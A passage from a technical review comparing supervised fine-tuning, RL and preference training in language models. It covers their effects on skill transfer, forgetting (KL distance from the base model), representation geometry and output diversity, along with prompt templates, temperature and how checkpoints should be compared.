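A third test measured whether safety training on cybercrime requests carried over to requests about violence. SFT raised Llama's share of safe answers to violent requests only from 33% to around 40%, and GRPO, which trains the model on its own answers, ended at about the same level.

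### What mathematical training does to other skills

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer by training Qwen3-14B-Base only on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, the model imitated correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. For RL, it wrote its own solutions and received rewards for correct answers through GRPO. The scores are percentages, and the SFT column is for solutions with long written reasoning.

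| Benchmark | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME24) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Spotting invented content (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

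The model learned competition mathematics with both methods, which also improved science and planning by similar amounts. The methods differed in the other four rows, where RL matched or improved on the base model and SFT did worse. SFT's 27-point drop on IFEval shows that the model lost an ability it already had, since the base model could follow those instructions.

Some of these scores probably measure format more than knowledge. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half of them right. The SFT model's score of 2.3% suggests that the scoring program couldn't read its output as answers. The base model's 10.7% on planning may have a similar cause, in which case the large gains there partly reflect better formatting. Users would still notice answers in the wrong format, but that problem is easier to fix than lost knowledge.

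Huan and colleagues also asked the models for a resignation email. In the SFT model's response, 158 tokens had a different rank among the candidates than in the base model, compared with 14 in the RL model's response. Many of the 158 were words a mathematician might write while checking a proof, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", so SFT had spread habits of mathematical reasoning to a request that didn't need them.

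RL showed the same advantage in an audit of more than 20 released reasoning models, but those models differ in their data as well as their training method. The audit also relies on an index that divides a model's average relative gain outside mathematics by its average relative gain in mathematics, so a model can score high by learning little mathematics. A second SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, gained only three points on AIME24, yet its index for other reasoning tasks was 742, compared with 80 for the RL model.

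The controlled experiment is better evidence, but it changes both the training objective and the source of the text. The SFT model learned from another model's text and the RL model from its own, and this difference could explain the result instead of the objective. The length of training may matter too. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that performance in other domains first falls during SFT on long reasoning, then recovers and exceeds that of the base model. An evaluation before the recovery would make SFT look worse than it is. The recovery requires good data and a capable enough model, since weaker models may copy the length of the reasoning without learning to reason. By contrast, in Lin and colleagues' runs on bare answers with fixed prompts, performance only got worse with more training.

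### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation for why RL causes less forgetting than SFT. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either SFT or GRPO and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at equal performance on the new task. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no forgetting, while SFT reached similar scores only with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

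They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. The best one was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Surprisingly, this works even though the prompts are unrelated to the skills the model forgets. It is also convenient, since nobody can test a model on everything it used to know.

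The earlier example shows why the methods differ. The base model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and A and B are both right. Filtering out the wrong answer raises A to 0.625 and B to 0.375. If the demonstrations happen to contain only B, SFT moves all the probability to B. Both resulting models are fully accurate, but the KL divergence from the base model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, is $\log(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$ for the filtered model and $\log(1/0.3) \approx 1.20$ for the SFT model. RL tends to stay close to the base model because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives, whereas training on demonstrations can move a model any distance.

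Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in a network small enough to train to completion. The network had to label images of digits as even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity, so many different output distributions were equally correct. They measured forgetting on images of clothing that it had also learned to classify. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and RL runs, while the size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how they measured it. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71%. The researchers attributed the rest to noise in their estimates, but it could also have other causes.

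If forgetting depends on how far a model moves from its starting point, SFT on labels that keep it close should cause as little forgetting as RL. In the digit task, the researchers calculated which fully accurate labelling was closest to the starting model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model caused as much forgetting as RL.

They also tested separately two features of RL that SFT lacks: sampling from the model itself and learning from wrong answers. On the chemistry questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while a method that contrasted right and wrong answers from fixed data behaved much like SFT. The difference between RL and SFT therefore comes from training on the model's own samples, known as on-policy training, and not from penalizing mistakes. This implies that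 DPO on a fixed dataset would behave like SFT, though they didn't test DPO.

The paper includes a proof that policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the nearest fully accurate distribution the model can represent. The proof uses repeated rounds in which the model samples answers, drops the wrong ones and refits to the rest. Ordinary gradient steps, however, let A's probability grow relative to B's, as in Sinha and colleagues' equation. A model that ends with all its probability on A has a divergence of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ instead of 0.22. If Shenfeld and colleagues' relationship holds in long RL runs, the drift that reduces diversity should also increase forgetting.

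They acknowledge that they can't explain why a shift on one task should disrupt others, and that the relationship may differ in the largest models. Their benchmarks also measure accuracy, so a model could score well on them and still have lost its calibration or its steerability, which Dierking and colleagues' one-sided RLHF runs destroyed.

### Changes in internal representations

A different explanation starts from the vectors a model computes internally. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (NeurIPS 2025), Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured the effective rank of these vectors for 15,000 text sequences. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the vectors vary. Like the Vendi score, it is the exponential of an entropy. In the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3.1 models, effective rank rose during SFT and DPO and fell during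 reasoning RL.

Li and colleagues associate the rise with a better fit to the training data and weaker performance on other data, and the fall with less varied answers. As evidence for the effect of RL, they report that on the AMC23 mathematics benchmark, the model after 2,400 steps of RL scored higher than the DPO checkpoint at pass@16 but lower at pass@256.

There is much less evidence about performance on other data. Li and colleagues took checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B from different points of pretraining and applied the same SFT to each, using a set of dialogues from Anthropic. The more pretraining a checkpoint had, the better the fine-tuned model predicted held-out dialogues and the worse it predicted answers from AlpacaFarm. This suggests that long pretraining makes a model more sensitive to the choice of SFT data. It doesn't show that SFT made any of the models worse than before, and they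 didn't run such a test for DPO or RL. They call their findings mainly correlational.

A higher effective rank doesn't mean more varied output. Effective rank rose during SFT and DPO in Tulu 3.1, but West and Potts found that the SFT and DPO checkpoints of the closely related Tulu 3 models were more predictable in games than the base model.

### How far the rule holds

The claim that "RL generalizes better than SFT" is most defensible for retention, but even there a more accurate rule would be that a model forgets less when it learns from text close to what it would have written anyway. Shenfeld and colleagues' method of training on a model's own correct answers causes about as little forgetting as GRPO. It could be classed as either RL or SFT, because it is the same as repeatedly sampling from the model and running SFT on the correct answers.

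Whether RL generalizes better than SFT on the trained skill depends on how narrow the data is. Chu and colleagues' SFT data followed a single rule, and RL does generalize better when the prompts are fixed. The SFT data for an assistant such as Olmo 3 has millions of examples with many different instructions, so SFT's drop from 80.8% to 1.3% on the navigation task is a poor guide to its effect on such a model. For preference training, Llama's nearly equal win rates on news don't support choosing online RL over DPO.

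The evidence on transfer is of intermediate strength. Huan and colleagues found a large difference between RL and SFT in programming, which formatting alone is unlikely to explain, but the result comes from one base model and one source of demonstrations. Running SFT on the RL model's own correct solutions to the same problems would show how much of RL's advantage remains when the training text is the same.

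Staying close to the starting model is also a disadvantage when the model can't yet do the task. SFT changes the model more, which makes it forget more, but learning a new skill sometimes requires that larger change. Chu and colleagues' RL runs that started from the base model made no progress, and Lin and colleagues had to give their models ten steps of SFT before RL had anything to reward.

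## How quality, prompt format and sampling affect the verdict

Most of the diversity scores so far count every sampled answer, including the bad ones, and each study used its own prompt format and temperature. These choices can change how much diversity a post-training stage seems to remove, and sometimes turn an apparent loss into a gain.

### Counting only good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety among unusable answers has little value. They measure effective semantic diversity, roughly the number of different usable answers in a fixed number of attempts. For code, they removed the task from 108 competition problems, leaving only a description of the input, so a model could write any program that accepts it. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something on every test input.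 Two programs count as the same if they always return the same outputs. The score is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the 32 attempts.

Suppose a base model writes 8 valid programs, 7 of them distinct, and a preference-tuned model writes 28, 14 of them distinct. The base model scores 0.22 for diversity and the preference-tuned model scores 0.44, even though half of the preference-tuned model's valid programs are duplicates, compared with one in eight of the base model's.

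Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and the Tulu models trained from them. SFT, DPO and RL models all scored higher than base models. RL models also scored clearly higher than SFT models, but that gain can't be credited to RL alone, because RL models didn't differ significantly from DPO models and Tulu 3 applies RL after DPO. Among valid programs only, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models. This fits the results of Karouzos and colleagues, who separated the loss of diversity in Olmo 3 into the removal of wrong answers and a narrower range of right ones.

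A language model judged the quality of each story written for 100 prompts and how much pairs of stories differed. The effective score multiplies the difference by the quality of both stories. The table uses a scale from 0 to 100 and averages the scores in the paper's appendix over three prompt formats.

| Model | Quality | Difference between stories | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
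| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, RL | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 50 | 66 | 15.3 |
| Tulu 3 70B, SFT | 62 | 55 | 19.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 90 | 27 | 18.5 |
| Tulu 3 70B, RL | 91 | 26 | 18.1 |

SFT raised effective diversity at both sizes, but DPO and RL did not raise it further. The paper's statistical summary instead reports a very large gain from SFT to RL on stories, but in the appendix the RL model beats the SFT model in only four of nine pairings. Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models scored below their base models with every prompt format. The judge rated the 8B Instruct model's stories slightly worse than the base model's, which is odd for a finished assistant and may be due to a formatting problem.

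The score also counts quality twice, once for each story in the pair. Raising quality from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies the score by 2.25, so a model that improves this much can lose more than half its variety without scoring lower. That weighting may suit a writer who wants usable ideas from a few attempts, but it doesn't suit someone who reads the samples as a forecast, because filtering by quality changes how often each outcome appears.

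### Several answers merged into one

A model might also give similar answers every time because each answer already contains the alternatives. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested this in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, using 434 disputed yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones. They compared the base model Llama 2 7B with its chat version and with the same base model given instructions and three example answers in its prompt. They measured similarity as the share of word stems that two answers to the same question have in common, averaged over pairs from five samples.

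| Model | Yes/no: similarity | Yes/no: words | Open-ended: similarity | Open-ended: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.17 | 37 | 0.11 | 149 |
| Base with example answers | 0.23 | 203 | 0.24 | 261 |
| Chat | 0.36 | 412 | 0.34 | 552 |

The chat model's answers were more alike and much longer than the base model's. GPT-4 checked whether a chat answer covered the information in each base answer. The base answers containing information that the chat answer lacked were mostly unhelpful. On the disputed questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides and did so more consistently.

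Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional to Overton pluralism, two terms from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model is distributionally pluralistic if its answers match the spread of answers in a target population, and Overton-pluralistic if a single response presents the whole range of reasonable answers. Developers may now want the second kind. For example, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to cover many perspectives in one answer.

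A chat model's longer answer is probably better than any single base model answer for a reader who wants to know the arguments, but it is worse for one who needs the distribution of opinion. If a base model answers yes in 70% of samples and no in 30%, the samples estimate how opinion divides in its training text. A chat model that writes "there are good arguments on both sides" every time gives no such estimate. It could state the percentages, but stated probabilities have their own calibration problems.

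Merging several answers into one response is also impossible for many tasks. A player has to choose one move in rock paper scissors, and a story usually has one ending. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* acknowledges that Overton pluralism requires long answers and that distributions over short answers may need a different concept. The evidence is limited to 7B models and a low temperature of 0.5.

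In the middle row of the table, example answers in the prompt produced about a third of the rise in similarity on the yes-or-no questions and more than half on the open-ended ones, without any training. Part of this may be due to length, since longer answers on one topic tend to share more words. Still, a prompt that shows a base model how an assistant writes can narrow its output considerably, so the training stages may not account for the whole rise.

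### The chat template

Assistants normally receive requests inside a chat template, a fixed layout with special tokens that mark the user's turn and the assistant's. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five post-trained models the same requests with the template and as bare instructions. Diversity was higher without the template in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. On ROCStories, a set of short everyday stories to complete, removing the template raised the average embedding distance between completions from 0.19 to 0.38 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.39 to 0.56 for Tulu-3-8B-SFT. The Tulu model had only been through SFT, so the effect doesn't require preference training.

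The chat template's layout seems to affect diversity more than the exact tokens it uses. Replacing the special tokens with meaningless ones raised diversity only a little, and using the plain words "user" and "assistant" still produced less diversity than bare instructions. For a smaller Llama model, asking for creativity inside the template raised diversity on ROCStories from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for a bare instruction.

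However, a model without its template may also stop behaving like an assistant. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the same instruction data with and without a template, then tested both models. In the table, diversity is the embedding distance between stories written from the same prompt.

| Format in training | Format in testing | Diversity, WritingPrompts | Diversity, ROCStories | GSM8K accuracy | IFEval accuracy |
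|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.42 | 0.36 | 39% | 31% |
| Template | Bare instruction | 0.55 | 0.47 | 24% | 16% |
| Bare instruction | Bare instruction | 0.53 | 0.40 | 44% | 31% |

Without its template, the first model fell slightly below the base model's accuracy of 26% on school mathematics and 18% on following instructions. Removing the template seems to have suppressed part of what SFT had taught, and some of the regained variety may be text that doesn't do what the user asked. Accuracy on the code benchmark HumanEval, however, rose from 16% to 30%.

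The last row is better evidence that the template itself reduces diversity. The model in that row was tuned and tested on bare instructions. It was at least as accurate as the template model on both benchmarks in the table and more diverse on eight of the nine tasks, but the gain on ROCStories was small and the comparison covers only one 3B model. The main experiments don't measure a base model's diversity, so they can't show what share of the diversity lost in post-training is recovered by removing the template.

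Some of the drop that West and Potts measured at SFT may therefore come from the chat format. But the format narrows the output because training taught the model to answer in a particular way when the format is present, so the template is better understood as a trigger for the effect of post-training than as an alternative explanation.

### What temperature can restore

Sampling at a higher temperature often fails to fix a model whose answers are too alike. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) explains why by separating precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible as text of the desired kind, from recall, the share of the desired texts that the model's output covers. A higher temperature always makes the output more random, but it raises recall only if the added randomness reaches more of the desired texts.

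In most positions in a text, only a few tokens make sense. Suppose a model gives one good next token a probability of 0.95, another good one 0.04, and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over 100,000 bad ones. At a temperature of 1.2, the second good token rises only to 0.06, while the bad tokens together rise to 0.13. If every position were like this, the chance of writing 20 tokens without a bad one would fall from 82% to 7%. At a temperature of 2, the two good tokens together would keep less than 4% of the probability.

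In experiments by Verine and colleagues, raising the temperature improved recall little or not at all before reducing it. They tested Llama 3.1 models on hard programming problems, using the gain from pass@1 to pass@100 as a proxy for recall, and smaller models on stories. Yun and colleagues found that higher temperatures raised diversity much less with a chat template than without one.

Temperature works much better on multiple-choice confidence, where it can reverse a uniform sharpening of the answer-letter probabilities. But temperature applied token by token can't exactly reverse a sharpening of whole-answer probabilities, which typicality bias causes in theory. Suppose a story begins with X or Y with equal probability, and X leads to one story while Y leads to ten equally likely ones. Squaring the probabilities of whole stories and rescaling raises the share of X from 50% to 91%. Sampling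 token by token at a temperature of 2 lowers it only to 76%, because temperature adjusts the first token's probabilities without accounting for how many stories can follow each token.

Training can restore coverage that changing the temperature can't. Verine and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on stories with a modified loss that ignores tokens to which the model already assigns enough probability. Recall rose from 8.9% to 12.6%, while precision stayed at about 81%. For an instruction-tuned Llama model, a version of the same loss raised recall from 4.4% to 26.9%, but precision fell from 83% to 57%. The new losses were also less stable than the ordinary one. These results suggest that a stage's effect on diversity depends partly on the loss, which developers rarely revisit.

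### Differences that matter for the task

Most of the objections so far suggest that standard scores exaggerate the harm, but the scores can also miss it. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examines the emotional arcs and openings of stories written by models. Variety in both collapsed, even in models whose training included techniques for preserving diversity. Sixteen stories with different characters, settings and vocabulary could score as diverse on n-gram and embedding measures even if they all open with the weather and move from grief to acceptance. The paper traces the collapse to implicit signals in the preference data that training exploits and amplifies, though it calls this diagnosis preliminary. If the diagnosis is right, a method that rewards variety in wording or embeddings may not prevent this narrowing, and a study that tests the method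 with the same scores would still report success.

Other tasks need no variety. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) sorts prompts into categories and uses a language model to judge whether two answers differ in the way that matters for that category. For some prompts, the judge considers only whether the answers offer different perspectives. Answers that don't differ in the relevant way form one group. By this standard, ten phrasings of the same fact add no diversity, so a fall in embedding distance on a factual question may be harmless.

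This correction is sensible, but it makes the verdict depend on how someone classifies the prompt. A question about whether a policy works could call for one correct answer or for several viewpoints. Unlike the Vendi score, the number of groups also doesn't reflect how often each one appears, which a forecaster needs to know.

### What to hold fixed when comparing stages

A comparison of checkpoints before and after a stage should keep these things the same:

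- The prompt, including its layout and any example answers. Base models have never learned the chat template, so at least one test should leave it out for every checkpoint.
- The sampling settings. Temperature 1 with no cut-off for unlikely tokens shows the model's own distribution, and a second temperature shows whether the ranking of the stages depends on the first.
- The number of answers per prompt and, as far as possible, their length.
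- The quality bar. Researchers can keep sampling until each checkpoint has the same number of acceptable answers, and report how many attempts that took alongside the diversity of the unfiltered samples.
- The definition of a different answer, which should suit the task and be settled before anyone sees the scores.
- The starting checkpoint and the training data, if the claim is about a method such as DPO in general and not about one developer's use of it.
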